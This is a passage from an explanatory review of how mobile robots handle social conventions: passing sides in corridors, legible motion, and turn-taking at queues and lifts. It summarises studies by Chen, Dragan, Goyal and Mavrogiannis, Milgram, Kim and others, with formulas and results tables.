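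Suppose that passing Ana carries a penalty of 5 on either side, and the field adds 1 on the wrong side. The robot takes the usual side because 5 is less than 6. If a parked trolley adds 3 to the usual side, the total there rises to 8 and the robot goes the other way. The size of the field's penalty therefore determines how much inconvenience the robot will accept to follow the rule. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) notes that a later user study of Kirby's planner found improvements in some ratings. But the experiments with the planner did not include real-time detection of people or a comparison with a planner that had no social rules.

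A designer can also put the rule into the reward from which a robot learns. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that it is hard to specify exactly how people pass each other but easy to specify what they should not do. They added a penalty to the usual rewards for reaching a goal and avoiding collisions:

*R* = *R*<sub>col</sub> + *q* · *I*(*s* ∈ *S*)

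*R*<sub>col</sub> is the usual reward, *q* is a negative number and *s* describes the positions and movements of the two agents. The term *I* is 1 when *s* is in *S*, the set of situations that break the rule, and 0 otherwise. For a keep-right rule, *S* includes situations where an oncoming agent is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right. It also includes overtaking a slower agent just to the left, and certain positions when paths cross.

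Chen and colleagues trained one policy without the penalty, one with left-handed rules and one with right-handed rules. Right-handed rules mean passing on the right and overtaking on the left. In 200 random test cases with two agents, the results were:

| Training | Right-handed when passing | Right-handed when crossing | Right-handed when overtaking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
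| Left-handed penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| Right-handed penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |

Without the penalty, the agents developed their own convention, as self-play agents often do. They passed on the right and usually overtook on the right too, which Chen and colleagues point out mixes the two human systems. The penalty let the designer choose the side, but slowed the agents by a few hundredths of a second. In tests with four agents, the right-handed policy followed the rule less often, in 88 per cent of passes and about 70 per cent of crossings and overtakings.

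The set *S* does not have to be defined precisely. When Chen and colleagues made it 30 per cent smaller, training took 1,250 rounds instead of 700 but led to much the same behaviour. Much larger sets could make training unstable.

Chen and colleagues then put the right-handed policy on a vehicle that drove at walking speed through a busy campus building. In ten trips, an average of about ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. They report that the vehicle generally followed the norms, but they did not count how often it passed on each side or test it there without the penalty. The trial therefore shows that the policy could cope with real pedestrians, but it does not show that the side rule helped.

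The remaining approach infers people's preferences from recordings of how they walk. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers choose features of a path, such as its length, its distance from other people and which side it passes them on. A program then finds the weight for each feature that best explains the recorded paths. The designer does not need to know in advance which side people in that place usually pass on.

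Chen and colleagues object that these features vary from person to person, and even from one walk to the next, so the weights may not apply elsewhere. The problem seems less serious for passing side than for a feature like preferred distance, because individual differences matter little if a clear majority keeps right.

The approaches also differ in how easily a robot can change sides. The designer can change a cost in a moment by enlarging the other half of the field. Changing a reward requires retraining, which took Chen and colleagues about two hours for two agents and nine hours for four. Changing inferred preferences requires new recordings. It therefore makes sense to learn the side from observation but apply it as a cost, which is roughly what Johnson and Kuipers did with their wheelchair.

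### What recent planners add

In *SoGuDiff*, Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) developed a planner whose passing side can be changed without retraining. They used another planner, which penalized breaking various social rules, to generate example paths, each labelled with the rule it illustrated and how strongly it did so. They then trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step, to imitate the examples. At each step, the program compares the model's output with and without a requested side and exaggerates the difference. An operator can set the side anywhere from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

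The researchers measured the result on the same scale, where 0 means the robot passes equally often on each side. In 500 simulated scenes, the robot scored +0.76 when set to the right, −0.71 when set to the left and +0.07 with no preference. If every pass counts as either +1 or −1, a score of +0.76 corresponds to 88 per cent of passes on the right. Setting the control halfway gave +0.74 and −0.68, so the control mainly changes which side the robot prefers, not how strongly it prefers it.

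The side preference weakened when the settings for personal space, yielding and respect for groups were also at their maximum, with the score on the right falling from +0.76 to +0.41. A building manager who selected "keep right" would therefore get a stronger or weaker preference depending on the other settings. Very cautious settings for personal space could also make the robot freeze in dense crowds.

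These results do not show that the chosen side made meetings easier, because the simulated pedestrians avoided each other but did not react to the robot. A robot set to pass on the left would have scored the same among people who all kept right. Schaible and colleagues also ran the planner on a physical robot, which passed on the side they selected, but this was only a demonstration.

Shiba and colleagues tested people's reactions directly, with a delivery robot intended for apartment buildings in Japan. It normally drives down the middle of the hallway. When it detects someone coming, it moves to the left while they are still 8 metres apart. The planner does this by adding a cost to each short stretch of a possible route:

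0.5 − 0.5 (**v** · **d**)

The arrows **v** and **d** each have length 1. One points along the lane the robot should use, and the other points along the stretch it is considering. The penalty is therefore 0 for driving with the lane, 0.5 for driving across it and 1 for driving against it. This attaches the side rule to the hallway instead of to each person.

The team compared this early lane change with continuing at the same speed, slowing down, and stopping when close to a person. Forty-two employees who had lived in Japan for at least a year walked towards the robot in a mock-up hallway. On average, they rated the early lane change 5.2 out of 7 for safety and 5.5 for smoothness, higher than all three alternatives. They also found it more polite than continuing or slowing down, though not clearly more polite than stopping. It did not help people walk faster. No behaviour was clearly best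 at blind corners, where the robot could not detect anyone 8 metres away.

However, the robot also drove on the left in all three alternatives, so the study cannot show whether people cared which side it passed on. The lane change differed in that people could see the robot move over for them, and it left them about 20 centimetres more room. In a pilot study with ten people, some felt anxious when the robot drove along one side from the start, because they could not tell whether it might suddenly move out. An early, visible move may therefore matter more to people's comfort than being on the correct side.

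In *RLSLM*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a different asymmetry. They trained an agent with a penalty for causing discomfort, based on earlier experiments with people. Discomfort falls with the square of the distance and is greater in front of a person than behind. In 42 test scenes, the agent walked in front of the person 5 times, compared with 23 when the researchers removed the effect of facing direction.

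Thirty people then watched agents walk past them in virtual reality and rated how comfortable they felt. The new method averaged 4.21 out of 5, more than a point above both COMPANION and ORCA. Everyone the agent had to pass was standing still, so this result does not show that facing direction matters more than passing side. The field is also the same on a person's left and right. If Ana walked straight towards the agent, passing her on either side would cause equal discomfort, and the agent would need some other way to choose a side.

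### People who do not follow the rule

A fixed side rule could make a robot brittle. Some people will go the other way, some will be leading a group, and some will use wheelchairs that cannot easily move sideways. How serious this is depends first on how strictly the robot follows the rule.

Suppose a block costs the robot 10 points and passing on the wrong side costs *w*. The robot keeps right, but Ben seems to be going left, with probability *r*. Staying on the right costs 10*r* on average, while switching costs *w* + 10(1 − *r*). The robot should switch when

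*r* > 0.5 + *w*/20

With *w* at 1, it switches once it estimates at least a 55 per cent chance that Ben is going left. With *w* at 5, it waits until the chance is 75 per cent, and with *w* at 10, it never switches. A penalty that large, like the one Nagahisa and colleagues used, would be unwise among people who sometimes break the rule. A small penalty breaks ties, but Ben's movements can override it, much as they override the assumption in Trautman's planner that he will make room.

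Even a flexible robot will not suit everyone. Some people in the Japanese study liked to see the robot respond to them, while others preferred to avoid it themselves while it carried on normally. If the robot and someone who prefers to avoid it both move over, they could still end up in each other's way.

Groups are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues' penalty considers only the nearest person. If Ana is leading a line of children spread across a corridor, the robot could be on the correct side of her and still be heading for the child behind. Some evidence suggests that a side rule can help with groups. In Schaible and colleagues' simulations, the robot spent 18 per cent of its time between people who were walking together when it had no side preference, and 9 per cent when it preferred one side, whether left or right. But the simulated pedestrians did not react to the robot, so the simulations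 could not show whether a group would split up or stop to let it through.

The evidence on wheelchair users is thinnest. Shiba and colleagues left children, older people and people with disabilities for later studies. In their three comparison behaviours, the robot left about 70 centimetres of walking space, enough for almost any adult on foot. Wheelchairs are often 60 to 70 centimetres wide, so a user would have little or no room to spare. In a hallway that narrow, keeping to the correct side would not be enough, and the robot would have to wait somewhere wider.

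### Whether the usual measures detect a side rule

Researchers often compare planners using measures calculated from recorded paths. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) checked eleven common measures against human judgement. They recorded 24 runs of a real robot among people, in eight situations such as passing, overtaking and crossing. Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated collisions.

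The researchers sorted the runs into two groups using the human ratings, then again using the computed measures, and compared the results with an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The grouping based on all eleven measures scored −0.04. The best selection of measures scored 0.54 and included the robot's speed, three measures of its closeness to people, and an estimate of how much it disturbed them. That selection was the best of 2,047 tried on only 24 runs, so it would probably do less well on new data.

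None of the eleven measures records the passing side. They cover things such as travel time, path length, turning, speed and distance from people, which don't change if every path in a recording is mirrored. A robot and a crowd that all keep left therefore get the same scores as they would if they all kept right.

The measures can still detect some effects of a mismatch. If real people keep right and a robot keeps left, the robot should take longer and come closer to them. But these effects disappear in simulations where pedestrians don't favor the same side or don't respond to the robot. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents using ORCA passed on the left and right almost equally often. A robot that learned among them would gain nothing by favoring one side, and a good score with them would not be evidence that it could fit in with people.

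Chen's and Schaible's teams checked the robot's passing side against the side its designer had chosen. A robot designed to pass on the left in Singapore would get a perfect score if it always did so, although people there only tend to pass on the left. To find out whether the robot fits in, researchers would also need to count how often people in the same place pass each other on each side.

They could also count failed attempts to pass. *Conflict Avoidance in Social Navigation* (Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) defines a conflict as a situation where two parties will collide unless at least one changes speed or direction. Most conflicts end without a collision, so counting collisions misses them. Winfield's count of repeated dodges is a more relevant measure in a corridor. With real people, counting the conflicts that took more than one change of course to resolve would show how often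 the robot and the person had chosen incompatible sides, and the researchers wouldn't have to decide beforehand which side was correct.

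## Showing which side the robot will take

Ana does not need to know a robot's rule about sides if she can see early enough which side it is taking. Motion is legible when an observer can tell early and confidently from it what the mover intends. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect if they already knew the intention.

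A robot arm may have to reach for one of two objects that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either object. If the arm first swings out to the right, the movement looks odd, but an observer soon knows that it will take the object on the right.

### From a movement to a belief

Bayes' rule connects the two properties:

P(intent | motion) ∝ P(motion | intent) × P(intent)

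The left-hand side is the probability that the robot has a certain intent, given how it has moved so far. P(motion | intent) is the probability that a robot with that intent would move this way, and P(intent) is the probability the observer gave that intent beforehand. ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer multiplies these two probabilities for each possible intent and rescales the results to add up to 1. Legible motion maximises P(intent | motion), while predictable motion maximises P(motion | intent).

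Suppose a robot is 5 metres from Ana in a corridor, and she has no idea which side it will take. She expects robots to behave as follows over the next second:

| Robot's movement | If it will pass on the right | If it will pass on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight on | 60% | 60% |
| Steps to the right | 38% | 2% |
| Steps to the left | 2% | 38% |

Driving straight on is the most predictable choice for a robot that will pass on the right, since it still has plenty of time to turn. But a robot that will pass on the left would most likely do the same, so Ana's estimate of the chance that the robot will pass on the right stays at 50 per cent. A step to the right is less predictable, but it raises her estimate to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95 per cent.

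A convention enters the calculation through P(intent). If Ana starts out 80 per cent sure that the robot will keep right, a step to the right makes her 99 per cent sure. A step to the left still makes her 83 per cent sure that it will go left. But if the convention is so strong that she starts out 95 per cent sure that the robot will keep right, the same step to the left only brings her to even odds, and the robot has to keep moving left for longer to convince her.

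Nobody can write such a table for every movement, so Dragan and her colleagues calculate the probabilities from a measure of efficiency, such as the length of the path. They assume observers expect efficient movement. For each possible goal, the program finds the most efficient route that begins with the movement so far and compares it with the most efficient route from the start. The larger the detour, the less probable the goal. The planner then looks for a path on which the true goal becomes probable early.

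Taken literally, this rewards ever greater exaggeration, because a wider swing always makes the other goal look less likely. But as the swing widens, people eventually conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. A robot that swung all the way to the corridor wall, for example, might look as if it were heading for a door. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limited how far a path could depart from the expected one. Exaggeration within the limit made the robot's intent clearer to people, but beyond it they became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

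The benefit was modest even within the limit. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed online viewers videos of a dot, a robot or a person moving towards one of two targets. Viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew which target it was. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The type of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

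Viewers also did not find the robot's direct reach any more expected than the curved one, and when the researchers asked five other people how it would move, they got five different answers. A planner that relies on one idea of efficient movement can therefore misjudge how people will interpret its movements. The viewers were only watching, but in a corridor Ana has to move while she works out what the robot is doing, and her movement changes what it should do.

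### Two ways to commit to a side

In a corridor, Ana needs to know which side the robot will pass on. *Social Momentum: A Framework for Legible Navigation in Dynamic Multi-Agent Environments* (2018) introduced a planner called Social Momentum, which represents the passing side by the angular momentum of the robot and the person, a measure of how they are turning about each other. If the two move along parallel lines, their angular momentum is proportional to their closing speed times the sideways gap between the lines. Its sign shows which side they will pass on, and its size shows how clear this is.

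If the robot and Ana approach each other at a combined 1.4 metres per second, along lines 20 centimetres apart, the product of speed and gap is 0.28. If the robot moves over until the gap is 60 centimetres, the product rises to 0.84. The planner rewards movements that increase the product without changing its sign, so a slight drift to one side by either of them becomes a wide, early move to that side.

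Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, used a different mechanism. The robot has an "opinion" *z*, which is positive when it leans to the left, negative when it leans to the right and 0 when it is undecided. The opinion changes at the rate

−*rz* + *u* tanh(α*z* + γ*h* + *b*)

The first term pulls the opinion back towards 0, with strength *r*. The second term pushes it to one side, depending on the robot's current opinion, the person's direction *h* and any built-in bias *b*. The weights α and γ set how much the current opinion and the person's direction count, and tanh keeps the combined influence between −1 and 1. The factor *u* is the robot's attention, which rises as the person gets closer.

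When the person walks straight at a robot with no bias, *h* and *b* are both 0. A small leaning *z* then changes at the rate (α*u* − *r*)*z*, so it fades while *u* is below *r*/α and grows once *u* is above it. In some of the trials, *r* and α were both 0.1, which puts the threshold at 1. Above the threshold, the robot cannot stay undecided, and chance disturbances determine which side it takes, much as a chance majority can determine which side a crowd takes.

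A designer could set the bias to match the local custom. In one set of trials the bias was 0.5 towards one side and γ was 3, so the person's direction outweighed the bias if its angle was more than about 9.5 degrees, where the tangent is 0.5/3. Cathcart and colleagues ran 90 head-on trials in an open room, telling people to walk straight on, bear left or bear right. When the robot's bias conflicted with the person's side, the robot started to follow its bias but quickly switched sides. When an unbiased robot met someone who walked straight on, it went left about as often as right.

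The mathematical guarantee is only that the robot will not stay undecided. It does not ensure that the person will understand the robot's choice or make a compatible one. The participants were told where to walk, so their behavior could not show whether they would. *Socially-Aware Opinion-Based Navigation with Oval Limit Cycles* (2024) later extended the method by adding a repulsive field around each person to prevent collisions, and *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025) applied the method to several robots at once.

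### Five controllers in one hallway

The most direct evidence on how people respond to such signals comes from two studies in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, published in September 2026 by Pranav Goyal, Andrew Stratton and Christoforos Mavrogiannis at the University of Michigan. Mavrogiannis also helped develop Social Momentum. In the first study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, built from room dividers, and placed coloured stickers on a pad at each end. A robot travelled the other way at 0.33 metres per second, so they repeatedly met it head-on.

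Everyone did one trial of about 80 seconds with each of five controllers, in varying order:

- **No signalling.** The robot made progress and avoided collisions, with no reward for showing its intent.
- **Destination.** The robot earned a reward for making clear which end of the hallway it was heading for. Since the direct route to one end cannot be mistaken for a route to the other, legible and predictable motion were the same here.
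- **Random side.** The program picked a passing side at random, and the robot signalled it by steering towards an imaginary goal to the left or right of the hallway's end.
- **Adaptive side.** The robot signalled in the same way, but chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take and could change it during the encounter.
- **Social Momentum.** The robot reinforced whichever side was already emerging.

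All five controllers used the same planner, which looked 3 seconds ahead. In the three that steered towards a real or imaginary goal, the planner gave the first step of the plan ten times as much weight as the last when scoring how clear the robot's intent was.

To measure when a conflict ended, the researchers calculated at each moment how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as over once this distance reached 0.8 metres and stayed at least that large until the two had passed. They also estimated how much of the avoidance came from the robot. People rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort from 1 to 9.

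| Controller | Conflict over before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No signalling | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People walked at about 1.1 metres per second, so they and the robot approached each other at about 1.4 metres per second. With Social Momentum, the conflict was typically over while they were still more than 2 metres apart, compared with only about 40 centimetres without signalling. One person described the robot that didn't signal as "almost always in my way".

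The timing differences between the three controllers that signalled a side and the two that did not were statistically significant. People also changed speed less abruptly with the three that signalled. They rated Social Momentum and the adaptive controller as more competent than the other three, and the adaptive controller caused less discomfort than the random-side or destination controller.

Signalling the destination was useless because Ana already knew that a robot coming down a corridor was going to the other end. It may have done harm, since the reward kept the robot on the direct line, where it was most in the way.

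The timing results are weaker evidence that people understood the robot than they look. The researchers added this measure after asking people directly whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was headed, and finding no significant differences in their answers. A robot that moves sideways also widens the predicted gap by itself, whether or not the person has understood where it is going. But people did more than three-quarters of the avoiding under every controller, so the robot's movement is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

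### When people are distracted

A signal can work only if the person notices it. The formula behind three of the controllers divides the cost of each intent by λ, a number representing inattention, before converting the costs into probabilities. Suppose a robot's first step would add 7 centimetres more to a route on the left than to one on the right. The formula gives an observer 91 per cent confidence that the robot will go right if λ is 3 centimetres, but only 56 per cent if λ is 30 centimetres.

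For the second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 people, who did the same task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used only three controllers: Social Momentum, the adaptive one and the one without signalling. These participants reported about twice as much mental demand as those in the first study and walked more slowly.

Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive controller and 0.81 without signalling. All three differences were significant. People also changed speed significantly less abruptly with Social Momentum than without signalling, but the difference was not significant for the adaptive controller.

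The ratings showed no significant differences between the controllers. No measure showed that distraction changed the controllers' relative performance, so the study did not support the researchers' hypothesis that signalling would help distracted people more than attentive ones. This does not prove that the benefit is equally large for both, because the study compared different groups of people and could have missed a modest difference.

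Conflicts also ended earlier than in the first study under all three controllers, even without signalling. Slower walking explains only a little of this, because it lowered the closing speed by about a tenth. Distracted people may have kept further from the robot as a precaution, in which case conflicts ended earlier partly for reasons other than people reading the robot's intent.

### Whether a signal can replace a convention

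Most encounters in the first study ended on one side, presumably the right, since the laboratory is in Michigan. The share was highest with the destination controller (81 per cent) and without signalling (76 per cent), and fell to 51 per cent with the random-side controller.

These figures suggest that a robot may not need to follow the local convention. The random-side robot did not follow the custom, but its early movement showed Ana which side it would take, something she would otherwise have predicted from the custom. Conflicts ended about a second sooner than with the two controllers whose encounters followed the custom most often. If so, a manufacturer could sell the same robot in Michigan and Singapore without teaching it which side people take in either place.

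The ratings support this argument less than the timings do. Signalling a random side changed how people moved but did not improve their opinion of the robot. Goyal and colleagues describe the destination and no-signalling controllers as the lowest rated, but the random-side controller got the same competence score as no signalling. Its discomfort score was slightly worse, though the difference was not significant.

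The two controllers with the highest shares were not following a custom, since both let the person choose the side. None of the five controllers deliberately moved early and clearly to the usual side. A robot that did so might have done better than all of them.

The random-side robot also differed from these two in how much room it left. In a hallway 2 metres wide, a robot in the middle leaves less than a metre on either side, while one that moves over early both shows its intent and leaves a wider gap. The Japanese apartment study has the same confound, since the robot that changed lanes early also gave people more space. The adaptive controllers add a third factor because they accommodated the person's apparent preference. One participant praised the adaptive controller for "giving me space", which could refer to any of the three.

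The conditions also favoured signalling. The robot moved at 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of walking pace. With the random-side controller, conflicts ended when the robot and the person were about 1.8 metres apart. If the robot had travelled as fast as the people, that distance would have left 0.8 seconds before they reached each other, instead of 1.22. The participants came from a university, averaged 22 years old and were fairly familiar with robots. They met each controller several times in a row, so they could partly learn what to expect instead of reading each signal afresh.

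Every encounter was also one-to-one. In a crowd, someone walking behind Ana may not see the robot's early step, and two parties coming to a blind corner cannot see each other. A shared custom can put them on compatible sides before they meet. The bias in Cathcart's controller could be used for this, with the robot starting on the usual side and switching only if the person clearly goes the other way.

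Signalling also works best when one party leads and the other follows. In the hallway, the random-side robot led and the person did 82 per cent of the avoiding. If two robots each picked a side at random and signalled it at the same moment, half their meetings would begin with a mismatch, however clear the signals were. A building full of such robots would need a rule for which one leads, and that rule could be a convention too.

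*Overlapping Social Navigation Principles* (Ikeda, Higger and colleagues, 2025), an online study, gives evidence against relying on signalling alone. Its 166 participants watched four videos of a four-legged robot coming round a corner and meeting someone in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. In one video the robot kept right, walked slowly and pointed its arm where it was about to go. In each of the others it left out one of these behaviours. Participants ranked the robot that did all three best and the one that did not keep right worst, below the one that did not gesture. They also considered the robot that did not keep right less safe than one that kept right but walked more than twice as fast, at 1.3 metres per second.

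But the robot that did not keep right took its normal path down the middle of the hallway, so it was in the way as well as breaking a custom. Viewers had also just watched a video of people walking on the right, which may have drawn their attention to the rule. They rated the robot's intended path as less clear when it did not keep right, even though it made the same gestures. Keeping right may have shown the robot's path better than the gestures did. If so, the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, since people in both preferred a robot that moved to one side over one that stayed in the middle.

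The online study does not show whether the robot has to take the usual side, because it included no robot that clearly kept left. In the hallway study, the robot clearly kept left in about half of the random-side encounters, but the published averages combine these with the encounters in which it kept right.

Goyal and colleagues propose varying signalling and compliance with the custom independently. In a suitable experiment, a robot would move over early or late, to the usual side or the other, and always leave the same final gap. If signalling can replace the custom, the robot that moves early should do equally well on both sides. If the custom still matters, the robot should do better on the usual side even when it moves early.

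Repeating the experiment in a hallway 4 metres wide, where people have ample room to pass a robot in the middle, would show whether an early move helps as a signal or only by clearing the way. Repeating it in Japan or Singapore would show whether the better side changes with the local custom. The Bayesian example suggests that the strength of the custom should also matter. A clear step to the left might cause little hesitation where 80 per cent of people keep right, but much more where nearly everyone does.

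The Michigan recordings may already contain part of the answer. The program chose the random-side robot's side by chance, so comparing the encounters in which it chose the right with those in which it chose the left would give a fair estimate of how much worse encounters go when a robot clearly signals the unusual side.

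## Who goes first in queues, at lifts and at junctions

Some encounters go badly if both parties do the same thing. Suppose Ana and Ben, both in a hurry, reach a lift that holds only one person. If one takes it and the other waits for the next lift, the first gets 3 points and the other gets 1. If both step forward, they block the doors and lose 2 points each. If both hold back, the lift leaves empty and neither gets any points.

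| | Ben goes | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes | −2, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Ana waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. Like the corridor, it has two equilibria. Either Ana goes and Ben waits, or Ben goes and Ana waits. Each prefers to go first, whereas in the corridor they did equally well on either side.

A rule that tells everyone to do the same thing can't settle who goes first, although it works for "keep right", even between two copies of the same robot. Two robots that always go first will block the lift doors, and two that always wait will let the lift leave empty. A workable rule has to give the parties different roles, so it must depend on something that differs between them.

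Ana and Ben could each toss a coin to decide whether to go or wait. If Ben goes half the time, Ana averages 0.5 points whether she goes or waits, so she has no reason to change, and the same is true for Ben. This is also an equilibrium, but a poor one, because half of all meetings end with blocked doors or an empty lift.

### Arrival order as a signal

"Whoever came first goes first" does much better. If Ben follows the rule, Ana should too. When she came first, she gets 3 points by going and 0 by waiting. When she came second, she gets 1 by waiting and loses 2 by going. The same is true for Ben if Ana follows the rule. If each of them arrives first half the time, each averages 2 points.

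This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A signal from outside the game tells each party what to do, and each does best to obey as long as the others obey. For Ana, the condition is

Σ P(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ P(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

Here *a* is the action the signal assigns to Ana, *a*′ is any other action, *b* is Ben's action and *u* is Ana's score. P(*b* | *a*) is the probability that Ben will do *b*, given that the signal has assigned *a* to Ana. Both sums run over Ben's possible actions.

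Many rules could settle who goes first. If the taller person always went first, a shorter person might have to wait for the same neighbour every day. If the last to arrive went first, people would start hanging back. "First come, first served" favours nobody in particular, and both parties can usually see who arrived first.

In some places, people also accept signals other than arrival order. In Pursuit's *Now we know*, Professor Haslam points out that patients in an emergency room generally don't mind if somebody with a worse injury goes ahead of them. *Cutting in Lines Social Norms in Queues* (2016) criticises sociologists for overlooking such exceptions, some of which benefit both the customers and the service's manager. A robot that followed only arrival order would therefore sometimes take its turn when people expected it to give way.

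The signal works only if the parties read it the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about who came first in a share *d* of their meetings. In half of those meetings each thinks it is their own turn and goes, and in the other half both wait, so they lose an average of 1 point each when they disagree. Their overall average is 2(1 − *d*) − *d*, or 2 − 3*d*. At 10 per cent disagreement they still average 1.7, but at 50 per cent they average 0.5, no better than tossing coins.

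### Why pushing in wrongs people

The calculation assumes that Ana and Ben choose at the same time. If Ben visibly steps forward out of turn, Ana does best to let him go, because she then gets 1 point instead of losing 2. Ben gets 3 points instead of 1, so he gains by breaking the rule, unlike someone who takes the wrong side of a corridor.

Arrival order therefore needs the support of a social norm, enforced by disapproval. If people reproach half of all intruders, a reproach must lower Ben's payoff by more than 4 points to outweigh the 2 he gains by intruding.

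In *Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines* (1986), the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues measured how often people object to queue-jumping. They sent assistants to 129 queues at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. According to Jeremy Dean's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, an assistant stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" and faced forward. The assistant left after a minute, or sooner if somebody objected.

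In some queues two assistants pushed in together. In some, one or two other assistants were already standing in line directly behind the gap, and they did not react. Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues (2014), in *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?*, reproduce the share of people in each position who objected:

| Intruders | Silent assistants behind them | Person just ahead of the intruders | First real customer behind them |
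|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22.7% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 21.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 15% |

Most reactions were mild. People took physical action, such as tapping the intruder on the shoulder, in 10 per cent of the queues, objected aloud in 21 per cent, and used hostile looks or gestures in 15 per cent.

Delay alone does not seem to explain why people object to an intruder. An intruder delays everyone further back by the same amount, yet nobody behind a single intruder objected when two silent assistants were in place. People apparently leave objecting to whoever stands directly behind the intruder. Some may also have taken the assistants' silence as a sign that they had agreed to let the intruder in. When no silent assistants were present, more than a fifth of the people just ahead of the intruder objected, even though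 they lost no time.

A follow-up at Grand Central Station tested whether the person directly behind the intruder would object, with 30 people in each of four conditions. *Investigating Human Interaction through Mathematical Analysis* (Brintzenhofe, 2023) reports that about 37 per cent objected when nobody stood behind them and 60 per cent when two people did, although their own delay was the same in both cases. When the intruder acted like a friend of someone already in line, the figures were 10 and 13 per cent.

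One of the researchers, Leclerc, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the person right behind an intruder is under pressure to speak up. Her team also found that people generally didn't mind delays caused by the service itself, such as a bank teller closing for a break. Whether people feel wronged by a delay therefore depends partly on its cause.

For *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) asked fans in overnight concert lines about imagined queue jumpers. Jarrett (2008) reports in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* that the fans were as upset about someone who pushed in behind them as about someone who pushed in ahead. Disapproving of an imagined queue jumper is easier than confronting a real one, so the study is better evidence of what people consider wrong than of what they would do.

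It remains puzzling that anyone enforces the rule among strangers who will probably never meet again. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) argues that people tend to be strong reciprocators, who follow the rule as long as others do and punish rule-breakers more harshly than self-interest would explain. That fits the Grand Central results, though behaviour in Milgram's queues suggests that many people would rather someone else did the punishing.

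### A delivery robot at the lift

In *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether people apply the same rule to a robot. Thirty people in South Korea each met a delivery robot, 69 centimetres high, in front of a lift that could take either the person or the robot. A researcher steered the robot by remote control. There were three versions:

- **Cutting in.** The person was already waiting, but the robot arrived later and boarded first.
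- **Yielding.** The robot was already waiting, but it let the person board first.
- **Arrival order.** The person was already waiting and boarded first.

The same 30 people also played customers who had ordered something to an office. They watched a 35-second video on a phone app, filmed from the robot's point of view, in which it did one of these three things. In a fourth version they saw only a progress display. Participants rated the robot and the service from 1 to 7:

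| | Cutting in | Yielding | Arrival order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders: how quick it felt | 3.07 | 4.94 | 5.51 |
| Bystanders: how sociable the robot was | 3.46 | 4.84 | 5.00 |
| Bystanders: acceptance | 4.10 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Customers: how quick it felt | 5.74 | 5.26 | 5.43 |
| Customers: how sociable the robot was | 5.30 | 5.16 | 5.23 |
| Customers: acceptance | 5.69 | 5.59 | 5.79 |

Bystanders rated the robot that cut in significantly lower on all three scales, but did not clearly distinguish between the other two versions. Customers' ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions. Customers cared more about being able to see what was happening, and the delivery felt slower to them when they had only the progress display.

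Kim and colleagues conclude that bystanders want a robot to respect the order of the queue but don't require it to give way to people. The experiment can't establish the second claim, because the person boarded first in both of the versions that bystanders liked. Bystanders who believed that people should always go before robots would have given much the same ratings as those who believed in arrival order. To distinguish these views, the experiment would need a version in which the robot arrives first and boards first.

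The customers' tolerance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the video lasted 35 seconds whatever the robot did, so yielding never made a delivery late. Customers might rate the robot differently if their lunch arrived cold because it had let eight people go ahead.

### Robots that ask to go first

A robot can also ask for an exception. *A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study with 335 people. They watched videos from the viewpoint of someone in a hurry, with heavy shopping, who has called a small lift. A humanoid delivery robot then drives up. Participants chose whether to let it go first, and those who did had to wait 30 seconds at their screens.

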